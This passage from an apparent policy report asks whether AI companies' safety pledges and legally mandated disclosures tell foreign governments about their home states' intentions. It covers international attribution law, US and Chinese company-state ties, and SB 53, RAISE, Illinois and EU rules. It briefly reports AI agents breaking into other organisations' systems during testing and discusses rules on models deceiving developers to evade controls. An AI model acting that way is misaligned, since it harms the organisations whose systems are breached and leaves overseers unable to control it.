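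If government backing is what makes companies act, however, they are probably responding more to what officials want now than to the commitments they signed in December 2024. Most of the visible changes came after Beijing began to worry about frontier models in the summer of 2026. That September, a new official framework explicitly added loss-of-control risks, which an earlier report from a state-affiliated think tank had ranked as a medium-to-low priority (AI Safety in China). Thorbecke also sees pressure from debates abroad, which is hard to separate from the government's influence because both grew in the same months.

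For a foreign government, this makes Chinese pledges both stronger and less dependable than Singer's argument suggests. Companies are likely to keep them while Beijing cares about the risk, and Beijing has its own reasons to care, since a ruling party preoccupied with control has little to gain from AI it can't control. But officials could lose interest, or decide that a rival's progress matters more. Lee (2026) reports in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* that China's foreign ministry has already dismissed American calls for a slowdown as "fearmongering".

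DeepSeek's next releases should provide better evidence than any further pledge. Its policy requires each model card to state which risks the company evaluated and why it decided to publish, so outsiders will quickly see whether the cards include this information. It would be more persuasive if DeepSeek built a model that matched the best closed ones and withheld the weights, despite losing downloads to a competitor.

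## Whether a company's pledge speaks for its home state

If DeepSeek did withhold its best model, American officials would learn something about DeepSeek, but they would still have to judge how much the decision revealed about the Chinese government's intentions. This is the problem of attribution. The company's promise might legally bind its state. It might bind nobody but still help predict what the state will do. Or foreign officials might believe, rightly or wrongly, that the company and the state are one. These possibilities need to be assessed separately, because a promise without legal force can be a good clue, and governments often act on false beliefs.

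### What the law attributes to a state

Lawyers use "attribution" more narrowly, to mean deciding which conduct counts as a state's own. The standard rules are in *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), a set of articles by the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts. The articles are not a treaty, but international courts often rely on them. Under Article 2, a state commits a wrongful act only if the conduct is attributable to it and breaches one of its obligations.

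A private company's conduct is not normally attributable to its state. The International Law Commission notes in its commentary that a state could in theory be held responsible for everything its citizens and companies do. International law avoids this, partly to respect the autonomy of people who act on their own account. Three articles contain the exceptions that matter most for an AI company.

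| Article | When a company's conduct counts as the state's | Hypothetical example |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | The law empowers the company to exercise governmental authority, and it is acting in that role | A company decides visa applications under a statute |
| 8 | The company is in fact acting on the state's instructions, or under its direction or control | A company breaks into a foreign network because an intelligence agency told it to |
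| 11 | The state acknowledges the conduct and adopts it as its own | A government publicly embraces a break-in that a company carried out by itself |

A voluntary safety pledge normally meets none of the tests for attributing a company's conduct to its home state. OpenAI was not exercising governmental authority when it signed the Seoul commitments, and there is no sign that the US government instructed it to sign. The Chinese commitments of December 2024 come closer to meeting Article 8 of the Articles on State Responsibility, because a consortium under a ministry's guidance organised them, but guidance probably falls short of the instruction, direction or control that Article 8 requires.

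Even if a company's pledge could be attributed to its home state, it would not bind that state. The articles on state responsibility determine who is responsible for a breach, and under Article 13 a state can only breach an obligation that already binds it. If Anthropic's weakened promise on pausing were attributed to the United States, the change would still violate no American obligation.

The Commission also distinguishes attribution from the authority to make commitments for a state. A head of state, head of government or foreign minister has that authority by virtue of the office, and can sometimes bind the state with public statements alone. In 1974 the International Court of Justice held that France had committed itself to end atmospheric nuclear tests because its president and ministers had said publicly that it would. A company's chief executive does not have that authority by virtue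 of the office, so the same statements from a French defence contractor would not have bound France.

States do have some duties concerning private conduct. In the Commission's example, private individuals seize an embassy. The host government is not responsible for the seizure itself, but it becomes responsible if it fails to take the necessary steps to protect the embassy or regain control of it. A government that knowingly let a company's AI agents attack foreign computer systems might be in a similar position. Any such duty would not depend on whether the company had published a safety framework.

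### Two ties between companies and states

A company's pledge can help predict what its home government will do, even though it doesn't bind that government, if the company and the state are connected in the right way. In an Oxford thesis, *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race*, Kot (2025) proposes two variables to describe this connection. The first is how subordinate private firms are to the state, as indicated by factors such as ownership, government seats on boards, subsidies and laws that compel firms to help. The second is civil-military integration, or how much civilian and military industries share technology, factories and staff. Kot argues that when firms are very subordinate and the two industries are closely integrated, foreigners can't tell peaceful uses of a technology from military ones and may treat all of it as military.

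Kot does not apply the variables to safety pledges, but they have different implications there. Subordination makes a company's conduct more informative about its government, because a subordinate company is unlikely to defy it. Integration makes the company's technology more likely to reach the armed forces, whatever the company has promised. So pledges should be least useful in a country with independent companies and a military that buys heavily from them.

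The thesis tests the theory on one case, American export controls on China.

| Period | Chinese firms and the state | Civilian and military industry | US export controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mao | No real separation | Heavily militarised economy | Total embargo until 1971 |
| Deng, Jiang and Hu | More separation | Arms factories turned to civilian goods; later, the military sought civilian technology | Looser |
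| Xi | Less separation | Less separation | Tighter |

The looser controls came to depend on separating civilian buyers from military ones, which makes sense only if officials think they can tell them apart. After the Tiananmen massacre of 1989, the United States stopped arms sales to China but went on selling dual-use goods to Chinese civilians. Under a 1996 rule, American firms could sell a civilian buyer in China a computer capable of up to 7,000 million theoretical operations per second without a licence, but the limit for a military buyer was 2,000 million.

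That confidence later faded. Kot counted 132 Chinese entities on the main US trade blacklist for military end use in May 2019, and 712 in March 2025. In October 2022 the United States largely stopped trying to distinguish among Chinese buyers of the most advanced chips and restricted sales to China as a whole.

The history fits the theory but is a weak test of it. Kot acknowledges that a single case can't establish a general rule, and the state of relations between the two countries explains much of the same pattern. In the 1980s, both countries feared the Soviet Union, so the United States let China buy torpedoes and artillery-locating radar, even though the Chinese state controlled far more of the economy then than it did later. Export controls are also an imperfect measure of fear, since the United States blacklisted Huawei in 2019 partly to gain leverage in trade talks.

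The thesis explains when Americans came to distrust Chinese firms, not whether they were right to. Kot thinks they misjudged China in the more trusting years too. In 1998, when Premier Zhu Rongji told former president George H.W. Bush that China was turning state enterprises into corporations, not privatising them, Bush reportedly answered that "we know what's going on".

### Chinese companies and the Chinese state

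Chinese AI companies are fairly subordinate to the state by Kot's indicators. A 2017 law requires organisations and citizens to cooperate with national intelligence work. State bodies have also bought "golden shares", very small stakes with unusual rights. A 1% stake in ByteDance's main Chinese entity let the internet regulator name a board member, who can reportedly veto decisions as minor as which content appears on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. Among Chinese AI firms with both state and private venture capital, 71% received state money first.

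It is less clear how often the state uses this influence. Some scholars Kot cites think the Communist Party's role in private firms has been more rhetoric than changed behaviour. But a foreign government can't easily tell whether they are right, and the laws would let Beijing use its influence whenever it wanted.

China's policy of military-civil fusion aims to use civilian technology, money and skilled staff for defence. Xi Jinping made it a national strategy in 2016, but practice initially lagged behind policy. According to official sources, less than 3.5% of relevant civilian enterprises took part in military development and production that year.

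More recent procurement records suggest a larger role for private firms in AI. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) draws on 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the Chinese military awarded in 2023 and 2024. Of the 338 organisations that won at least two contracts, 243 reported no state ownership, and these won 764 contracts, more than either state-owned enterprises or research institutions. But the state-owned enterprises' contracts were larger, averaging about $747,000 against $170,000 for the 243.

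Both numbers are uncertain because the notices exclude classified purchases and the ownership data rely on what firms disclose about themselves. The most successful of the 243 was iFlytek Digital, with 20 contracts. It had been a subsidiary of the speech-recognition company iFlytek, which reportedly sold its stake in 2021 to a group whose ultimate beneficiaries were iFlytek executives. A foreign analyst would therefore have trouble saying whether iFlytek itself supplies the military.

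DeepSeek shows that a company's technology can reach the military without the company's involvement. Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* reports that over about six months in 2025, the Chinese military issued dozens of procurement documents for tools based on DeepSeek's models. Other private firms won most of the contracts, and they did not need DeepSeek's permission because the models' weights are public. Some Chinese military researchers had doubts about the models, including a concern that one version tended to assign targets too aggressively.

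DeepSeek's policy of December 2026 does not limit military use, because it covers only the decision to publish the weights.

### American companies and the American state

American AI companies are less subordinate to their government than Chinese companies are to theirs. They have no party cells or golden shares, and they can refuse government business. But Kot cites scholarship finding that the United States has a larger and more mature defence technology system than China, and blends public and private institutions more deeply. China studied that system as both a model and a threat. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit exists to bring commercial technology into the armed forces.

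The leading AI companies are part of this system. Patell and Guest cite the Pentagon's July 2025 awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, with a ceiling of $200 million, as evidence that the government can acquire strategic capabilities from companies that remain independent. Under the Defense Production Act of 1950, the president can also require companies to accept government orders for national defence and to fill them first.

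Google's history shows how little a company's restraint can reveal about American policy. In 2018, after staff protests, Google decided not to renew its contract for Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage, and promised not to build AI for weapons. The Pentagon continued the project with other contractors. Google dropped the promise in February 2025, less than seven years after making it, and five months later was among the four companies that won Pentagon awards. A foreign official who took the 2018 promise as a sign of American restraint would have been wrong from the start, even while Google kept it.

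In a February 2026 dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon demanded the right to use the company's models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The administration threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act, and then President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products. Within a day, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon, which it said contained similar limits.

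Anthropic gave up government business rather than drop its restrictions, which was a costly signal of the company's intentions. But the American government fought the restrictions, which suggests that it did not share those intentions. The exception for surveillance also protected only Americans, so it would not have reassured a foreign ministry.

The Paris Call shows the same gap between company and state, since American companies signed it without their government.

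### What the Chinese military made of AlphaGo

Foreign officials may link a company to its state much more readily than the evidence justifies. The best-documented example is the Chinese military's reaction to AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program that plays the board game Go. AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 and, Lawfare reported, the world champion Ke Jie at a summit in China the following year.

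The original study appears in Xiao's *Three Papers on the International Political Economy of AI*, a dissertation that Columbia University published in 2025. Xiao assembled more than 11,000 Chinese military publications and estimated AlphaGo's effect on them with the synthetic control method, in which a researcher builds a weighted average of comparison cases that moved in step with the case of interest before an event. If the two diverge afterwards, the researcher attributes the gap to the event. Xiao found that AlphaGo's release caused a significant increase in the Chinese military's publications on military AI, and called it a "Sputnik moment" for China.

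Xiao also read the texts to find out why, and found that Chinese military researchers were treating DeepMind's abilities as a signal of American power in AI. In the passage that Patell and Guest quote, Xiao writes that the researchers "viewed private firms' capabilities as an extension of state capabilities".

Google bought DeepMind, the London laboratory that built AlphaGo, in 2014, and DeepMind's founders reportedly made Google promise not to put their technology to military use. The promise seems not to have reassured observers in the Chinese military, if they knew of it. According to *Scaling Artificial Intelligence for Digital Wargaming in Support of Decision-Making* (2024), they took AlphaGo's victory over Lee Sedol, along with AI's success at poker, as proof that AI could be applied to wargaming. American defence writers also draw military lessons from AlphaGo. *Attracting Commercial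 Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2025) cites the program's victories as evidence that AI can find patterns in behaviour that an adversary neither planned nor noticed.

The Chinese researchers had other reasons to connect American AI with the American military. Around 2014 the Pentagon adopted its Third Offset Strategy, a plan to widen its technological lead over China and Russia. *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI*, a study of 140 Chinese articles, quotes an author at a state-owned defence company who cites that strategy as a reason for China to catch up urgently. AlphaGo might have caused less alarm if it had come from a company whose home government had no such plan.

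American officials make a similar assumption about China. Kot reports that Antony Blinken, then Secretary of State, said that in China "there's really no distinction between private companies and the state". The CNAS report *Red Lines* (2026) likewise says that the Communist Party collapses the boundaries between the state, the military and the private sector.

Neither China nor the United States would necessarily treat a company's restraint as restraint by its home government. AlphaGo was evidence of what a company could do, and Xiao's finding is also about capabilities rather than restraint. A government can buy or commandeer what a company has built without having to keep the company's pledges. A cautious Chinese official could therefore, without contradiction, count every American model as an American asset and ignore every American pledge. An American official could likewise fear DeepSeek's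 models and dismiss its red lines.

### How much doubt about attribution matters

The updating rule can include this doubt. In the earlier example, a company's costly act had a probability of 0.7 if its home state was restrained and 0.2 if it was aggressive, and it raised the official's belief in restraint from 25% to 54%. That assumed that the act reflected the state's intentions. Suppose the official now thinks there is only a 30% chance that it does. Otherwise the company acted for reasons of its own, with a probability of 0.45 whichever kind of state it lives in. All of these numbers are invented. Then:

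P(act | restrained state) = 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.45 = 0.525

P(act | aggressive state) = 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.45 = 0.375

The ratio falls from 3.5 to 1.4, and the official's belief in restraint rises only to 32%. The table gives the result for other levels of attribution.

| Chance that the act reflects the state | Belief in the state's restraint afterwards |
|---|---|
| 10% | 27% |
| 30% | 32% |
| 60% | 40% |
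| 90% | 50% |
| 100% | 54% |

If the official is only 10% sure that the company's conduct reflects the state's intentions, the costly act persuades no more than the cheap safety pledge did when the official took it as a direct sign of those intentions. The government in the earlier example would tolerate a 5% risk of subjugation. If it is 30% sure of the link, the risk is 6.8%, compared with 4.6% if it were certain, so it still has a reason to attack. It would have to be 90% sure before the risk fell to 5%.

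### Independent companies and obedient ones

A company that reliably follows its government's wishes can be less reassuring than an independent one, because an aggressive government could order it to look restrained. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a subordinate company's act reflects the state, and that an aggressive state would arrange the act with a probability of 60% instead of 20%, because the company bears the cost and the state gets the credit. The official's estimate of the probability that the state is restrained then rises only to 28%, compared with 32% for the independent company.

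An independent company cannot speak for its state, which is the usual weakness of American pledges. A company subordinate to its state may be repeating the government's position, which is the usual weakness of Chinese pledges. Singer argued that government backing makes a Chinese company more likely to keep its promise, but it also gives foreigners a reason to ask why the government wanted the promise made.

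A subordinate company's act is not always weaker evidence about its home state. If there is only a 0.4 probability that an aggressive state would stage the act, belief rises to 36%. It therefore matters how much the state would lose by staging it. A state loses almost nothing when a company publishes a policy, and little when a company weakens only the public version of a model, as Moonshot may have done. It would lose much more if its military also had to give up a capability.

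Disclosures that embarrass the state, such as Shanghai AI Lab's warning about two DeepSeek models, are harder to explain as government scripts, because a government dictating findings for foreign readers would have little reason to include them. The warning is good evidence that some Chinese institutions will report hazards before they cause accidents, but it doesn't show what China would do with a decisive lead.

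A government can also make the commitment itself, as France did over its nuclear tests. Foreign officials would then no longer have to guess whether the company spoke for its government, though they would still have to decide whether to believe that government.

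## How legal duties change the value of disclosures

A government that doesn't want to make its own promises about AI can require its companies to publish more. California has done so since January 2026, the European Union (EU) began enforcing its rules in August 2026, and New York and Illinois will follow in January 2027. A foreign reader can't take a legally required safety report as a sign of the company's goodwill, but the company risks a penalty if the report is false.

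### What a mandate adds and takes away

Publishing test results is weaker evidence of a company's commitment to safety when the law requires it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a committed company would publish voluntarily with probability 0.9 and a careless one with probability 0.5. The committed company is then 1.8 times as likely to publish, so by Bayes' rule an official who starts with a 25% belief that a company is committed moves to 38% on seeing its results. If a legal duty raises the two probabilities to 0.99 and 0.97, the official's belief barely moves from 25%.

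Penalties for false statements make the contents of a company's safety report better evidence. Suppose a company with a safe model would report a good result with probability 0.95 under any law. Without a penalty, a company with a dangerous model might report one with probability 0.6, by choosing easy tests or flattering wording. An official who initially thought the two kinds of model equally likely would put the chance of a safe model at 61% after reading a good report. If fear of prosecution cuts the 0.6 to 0.2, the official would put it at 83%.

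How far a real law lowers that probability depends on the size of the penalty, the chance of getting caught and what the law counts as false.

### California, New York and Illinois

Of the three main American state laws, only California's SB 53 is already in force. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and most of its duties fall on those with yearly revenue above $500 million. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), these larger companies must publish a safety framework, comply with it, and publish any important change within 30 days, with a justification. By the time they release a new model, they must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved.

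A developer can satisfy SB 53 by including the required summaries in its system card, so the cards of the largest American developers are no longer purely voluntary. Some version of the card for Claude Mythos Preview was probably compulsory, because SB 53 counts making a model available to a third party for use as deployment, and Anthropic's technology partners had access. A foreign analyst should therefore give Anthropic credit only for what it added to the required summaries, which was presumably a lot in a 244-page document.

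California's government receives more information than the public does. Large developers send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries, normally every three months, of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. They also report critical safety incidents to the office within 15 days. Both kinds of report are exempt from the state's public records law. The office may pass incident reports to the federal government, but the law does not mention foreign governments.

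New York's RAISE Act reached its final form on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). It shortens the deadline for incident reports to 72 hours. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) lets the responsible office share reports with "other governmental entities" at its discretion. That phrase isn't limited to American entities, so New York could in principle warn a foreign government about an accident, though it would hardly send a rival the details. Privately held developers also have to tell the office who owns 5% or more of them. That could help a foreign government judge how closely a company is tied to its state, but the only thing the act clearly requires the office to publish is a list of the companies that have filed.

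Illinois's SB 315 is the only one of the three laws to require annual independent audits, starting in 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor sees the unredacted versions of everything the company publishes. Neither the auditor nor the company may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The company then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report.

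The table compares these laws with the European and Chinese regimes.

| Regime | Status in December 2026 | What companies disclose, and to whom | Timing | Largest penalty | What stays confidential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force | Framework and model reports to the public; internal risks and incidents to the state | Model reports by release; incidents within 15 days | $1 million per violation | Incident reports and summaries of internal risks |
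| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | As in California, plus ownership to the state | Incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million | As in California |
| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect 1 January 2027; framework duty and audits from 2028 | As in New York, plus a yearly audit report to the public | Incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million | As in California, plus the unredacted audit |
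| EU AI Act | In force; AI Office able to enforce the model rules since 2 August 2026 | Summary of training content to the public; documentation and replies to the AI Office | Serious incidents without undue delay | 3% of yearly sales | Trade secrets and other sensitive material |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary | Framework and model reports to the AI Office | Model reports by release | None of its own | Most of what signatories submit |
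| China's filing rules | In force | Security assessment to the internet regulator | Before public launch | Suspension of the service | The assessment |
| China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 | Voluntary guidance | Nothing compulsory | None | None | Not applicable |
| China's general AI law | Planned | Nothing yet | None | None | Not applicable |

Common formats also help a foreign analyst, who can read several companies' answers under the same headings. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the two states' required frameworks and model reports as identical, and the Illinois law lists the same ten subjects for a framework. The Illinois law also calls for machine-readable risk summaries, so that outsiders can check claims more easily. But each company still chooses its own thresholds, as under the Seoul commitments.

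### What the state laws leave out

All three laws exclude the "lawful activity of the federal government" from their definition of catastrophic risk. A developer that sells the Pentagon a model for attacking foreign networks therefore does not have to assess the danger of that use under these laws. Companies may also redact what they must to protect US national security, and California's law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. The laws therefore most clearly allow companies to withhold the information that a rival government wants most.

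The rules on redaction help a little. A company has to keep the unredacted version for five years and, as far as its reasons for secrecy permit, describe what kind of information it removed and why. A foreign reader can therefore at least tell that something is missing.

Some serious accidents may not legally count as incidents. Under California's definition, losing control of a model is a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. Other events qualify if they realise a catastrophic risk, which involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. An event also qualifies if a model deceives its developer to get around its controls, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents seem to have hurt nobody when they broke into Hugging Face. Unless the deception clause applied, OpenAI may have had no duty to report the break-in,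 and its 37-page public account would have been voluntary.

The penalties under California's SB 53 are small for large AI companies. An analysis for the California Legislature lists late changes to the bill, including a cut in the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. The legislature also exempted misleading statements that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. A third change, which made risk assessments of internally used models confidential, probably reduced the law's value to foreign governments the most. Earlier versions of the bill would have let anyone read about the stronger models that system cards usually leave out.

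The ban on misleading statements is probably easier to enforce against lies than against vague statements. Anthropic's phrase "not yet by a factor of 2" probably would not violate the ban, because it was accurate and arguably reasonable.

Making companies comply with their own frameworks is more promising. OpenAI's dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex arose a month after SB 53 took effect, so California's attorney general, who alone can bring such a case, could have asked a court to decide whether OpenAI had followed its framework. From 2028 the Illinois auditors will have to examine similar questions every year. But they will not judge whether a company's thresholds are sensible, and a company can still loosen its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification. The fines may even encourage companies to write vaguer frameworks, which are harder to violate.

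US state law is also an imperfect guide to national intentions. In international law, the acts of California's legislature count as acts of the United States, but the legislature does not command the armed forces or conduct foreign policy.

### The EU's power over foreign developers

The EU is a special case because it can demand information from American companies directly. Under the AI Act, companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU must publish a summary of their training content, which they disclose little about voluntarily, and document other matters for the authorities. Developers of the most advanced models must also reduce large-scale risks. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological and nuclear incidents among these risks.

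The code of practice is a voluntary way to show compliance with these duties. It also encourages a common format. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers, draws mainly on the code's safety and security chapter. Because signing is optional, others can still learn something about a company from whether it signs. In 2025 Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

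Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner responsible for technology, said that requests for information and, where necessary, access to models would become mandatory in August 2026 (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). By 26 August the Commission had sent requests to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). An EU fine of 3% of yearly sales would be $600 million for a company with sales of $20 billion, compared with $1 million for a violation in California.

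The EU's AI Office soon used these powers with OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies had voluntarily given it documents after their models broke into other organisations' systems that summer. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Euronews report that the AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for more. This is one of the few known cases of a foreign authority assessing what these companies volunteered. The AI Office was enforcing the law, though, not judging American intentions, and a government that only wanted a general idea of the companies' safety practices might have settled for less.

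In early December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, wrote that they could open that month or be delayed until January. The Commission publicly confirmed only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies. Among other things, it wanted to know whether the break-ins had affected organisations in the EU.

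The investigations may face a legal obstacle because the AI Act exempts research and both sets of break-ins happened during testing. Some lawyers therefore doubt that the Act covers them, but people familiar with the plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks. If the lawyers are right, the EU's powers are weakest over unreleased models, which are also the models foreign governments know least about.

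The EU's example would be hard for a rival state to copy. The EU has leverage because companies that want European customers have to answer the Commission. Anthropic does not offer its models in China, so Beijing can't pressure it by threatening its sales there. These legal powers work best between countries that trade freely in AI, and those countries usually have less to fear from each other.

A finding by the European Commission could still be useful to governments outside the EU. A Chinese official might trust the Commission's conclusions about OpenAI more than an American evaluator's, and an American official might trust its conclusions about a Chinese developer more than a Chinese evaluator's. But the Commission has to protect trade secrets, so outsiders would mostly see its conclusions and not the evidence behind them.

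### China's filing rules and official guidance

China's government learns far more from its binding rules on AI than foreigners do. Since August 2023, companies that offer the Chinese public generative AI services capable of influencing public opinion have had to carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The regulator publishes lists of approved services but not the assessments, which mostly cover prohibited content and data handling. A foreign analyst can see that DeepSeek has a filing, but not whether anyone checked if its model could help with biological weapons. The rules also don't apply to models that a company never offers to the Chinese public.

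The AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 covers more of the severe risks but imposes no duties. TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee, released it on 14 September 2026, and Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reports that the committee drafted it under the regulator's guidance. In an interview in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the legal scholar Wen Yuheng says the framework can still affect companies because regulators can use it as a ruler to measure their conduct. Wen also thinks that companies that follow it will earn more trust from their users.

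A foreign government can attribute TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) to the Chinese state more easily than it could a company's policy, because state bodies issued it. The preface warns that AI is showing signs of recursive self-improvement, and that people should watch whether its development might outrun their foresight and control. The document includes a full English version, so its drafters evidently expected foreign readers. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) had already found growing concern about loss of control and the misuse of open-source models in the previous version.

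The framework is better evidence of what Chinese officials worry about than of what they will do. It names promoting AI innovation as the first priority, and because it is only guidance, it doesn't require companies to publish results. A general AI law could create that duty. The State Council, China's cabinet, put one on its legislative plan in 2023, but foreign governments can't count on a law that is only planned.

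### What silence reveals

Where no law requires disclosure, a foreign analyst can sometimes learn from a company's silence. Buyers should assume the worst of a seller who could prove quality for free but doesn't, and this reasoning, applied earlier to redactions, also applies to companies that stay silent. It works only if outsiders can check what a company discloses, since otherwise the most dangerous company would claim to be safe.

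Suppose three developers have models with true risk scores of 2, 5 and 8, where a higher score means more danger. A foreign government knows the three scores but not which developer has which. It assumes that each developer that stays silent has the average score of all the silent developers.

1. If all three say nothing, the government assigns each a score of 5. The company with the 2 looks worse than it is, so it discloses.
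2. The average of the remaining two is 6.5, so the company with the 5 now gains by disclosing too.
3. Only the company with the 8 is left, and its silence gives it away.

However, disclosure usually takes staff time, and it may help competitors or attract lawsuits. Suppose these drawbacks lead a company to disclose only if doing so improves its apparent score by more than 2 points. The company with the 2 still discloses, because it gains 3 points. The company with the 5 would then gain only 1.5, so it stays silent, as does the company with the 8. The government treats both silent companies as a 6.5, which is too harsh on the company with the 5 and too lenient on the company with the 8.

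A more suspicious government would get more disclosure. If it assumed from the start that any silent company had an 8, the company with the 5 would gain 3 points by disclosing, enough to outweigh the cost.

The lack of safety disclosures for 813 Chinese releases is poor evidence that the models are dangerous, because even a developer with good results may publish nothing to avoid the burden of disclosure. Other companies may have no results to disclose, which would mean they were careless but not necessarily that their models are dangerous.

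With a mandate, the government would learn which silent company had the 5 and which had the 8. This is valuable mainly because the company with the 8 would never have volunteered that information. But the mandate has to cover the right facts and make lying risky. If the company with the 8 could claim a 5 at little risk, the government still couldn't tell the two apart.

### Mandated, voluntary or combined disclosure

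For a government worried about accidents, mandated disclosure is usually better evidence than voluntary disclosure, especially once auditors check it, because the careless companies it most needs to hear from are the least likely to volunteer information. Voluntary disclosure is better evidence of a company's goodwill, provided the company gave something up to make it and outsiders can check it.

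Required and voluntary disclosures work best together when the legal minimum is clear, because an analyst can then treat the required facts as fairly reliable and anything beyond them as the company's choice. METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic are a good example of such a choice. SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it uses outside evaluators, but not to give them access for that long or to let them publish their disagreements with it. When the law is vague, readers can't tell which disclosures are voluntary.

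None of these combinations reveals much about what the home state plans to do with AI. A law that made the defence ministry publish limits on its own use of models would reveal more, but the American laws exempt that kind of activity, and the EU's AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military or national security purposes.

### If the home government deregulates

The American laws could be temporary. On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order announcing a national policy of minimal burdens on AI, and Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* warned that the act might face federal opposition as a result. New York's governor still signed the original act days later, according to the National Law Review. California's law expressly does not apply where federal law pre-empts it, so Congress could override much of it.

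If that happened and nothing replaced the state laws, publishing would again be voluntary. Companies that kept publishing would earn more credit abroad than they do now. But the special penalties for false statements would disappear, so each report would be less reliable. In the earlier example, a good test result would again raise the chance that the model is safe to only 61%, instead of 83%. The companies with the worst results would probably stop publishing first.

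The repeal would also be an act of the national government, so foreign officials could interpret it without guessing about any company. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 30% chance that a restrained government would remove the duties without replacing them, and a 50% chance that an aggressive one would. A rival that had seen a 25% chance that the American government was restrained would lower its estimate to 17% after the repeal. The drop should be smaller if Washington mainly wanted to spare companies from differing state rules, and there might be none if Congress enacted equally strict national duties instead.

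European law would preserve some of the lost information for as long as American developers wanted European customers. The EU has also been loosening its rules, but so far it has postponed the duties for high-risk uses of AI, such as those in regulated products, and kept the duties for developers of general-purpose models. Much of what American developers would still have to disclose would go to officials in Brussels, and the Chinese government would see only the parts that the companies or the Commission chose to publish.

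## Company lobbying on national rivalry and its effect on reassurance

OpenAI was asking Washington to override state AI laws, partly because of China, before California, New York or Illinois had passed their present ones. In March 2025, Lehane, OpenAI's vice president for global affairs, sent the White House the company's proposals for a national AI plan (Lehane, 2025). Lehane counted 781 state AI bills that year and proposed exempting companies that worked voluntarily with the federal government from state rules on the security of frontier models. Lehane wrote that China stood to benefit from state laws because states could enforce them more easily against American companies than Chinese ones.

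Chinese officials who read OpenAI's system cards can also read this letter. In it, OpenAI opposes the kind of law that makes safety reports more believable, and cites competition with China as a reason.

### What companies have asked Washington to do

Lehane also wanted the AI plan to ensure that "American-led AI" prevailed over "CCP-led AI" (AI led by the Chinese Communist Party). The letter sorts countries into three tiers and would bar the lowest, China and a few countries aligned with it, from "democratic AI systems". But one of its principles for democratic AI is that governments should not use AI to threaten or coerce other states. This would be a valuable assurance if the US government gave it, but OpenAI states it only as a principle, in a letter about beating China, the country that most needs the assurance.

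Just Security found that nearly every submission on the plan, like OpenAI's, expressed concern about China's rapid progress. In January 2025 Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling President Trump that "America must win the AI war". Six weeks later *Superintelligence Strategy*, which Scale AI's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, co-wrote, described states as competing to safeguard themselves rather than out of a desire for dominance.

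The fullest statement of this position is Anthropic's *2028* (2026), published on 14 May, while Trump was meeting Xi Jinping in Beijing. It describes two possible futures. In the one Anthropic wants, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones and the lead is growing. In the other, Chinese developers are only a few months behind and China puts AI to use faster. To reach the first, Anthropic asks the US government to tighten controls on chips, stop Chinese developers from "distilling" American models (training their own models on the American models' answers), and promote American AI abroad.

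Anthropic supports talks with Chinese experts on AI safety, but thinks the talks would be most productive if the United States had a large lead. It expects such a lead to deter aggression and give Washington leverage over Beijing on trade, strategic competition and AI governance. That lead may look to a Chinese official much like the decisive advantage that Patell and Guest think could tempt a rival into a preventive war.

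Anthropic has consistently supported export controls on chips. Its head of national security, Chhabra (2025), urged senators in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* not to allow exports of chips such as Nvidia's H200, and wrote that AI companies have a responsibility "to put America's national security first". Seth (2026), in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*, reported that the company called again for tighter controls in July. A company that puts its country's security first can still be careful about accidents, but foreigners will find it harder to think of it as independent of its state.

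### Bans on Chinese-owned customers

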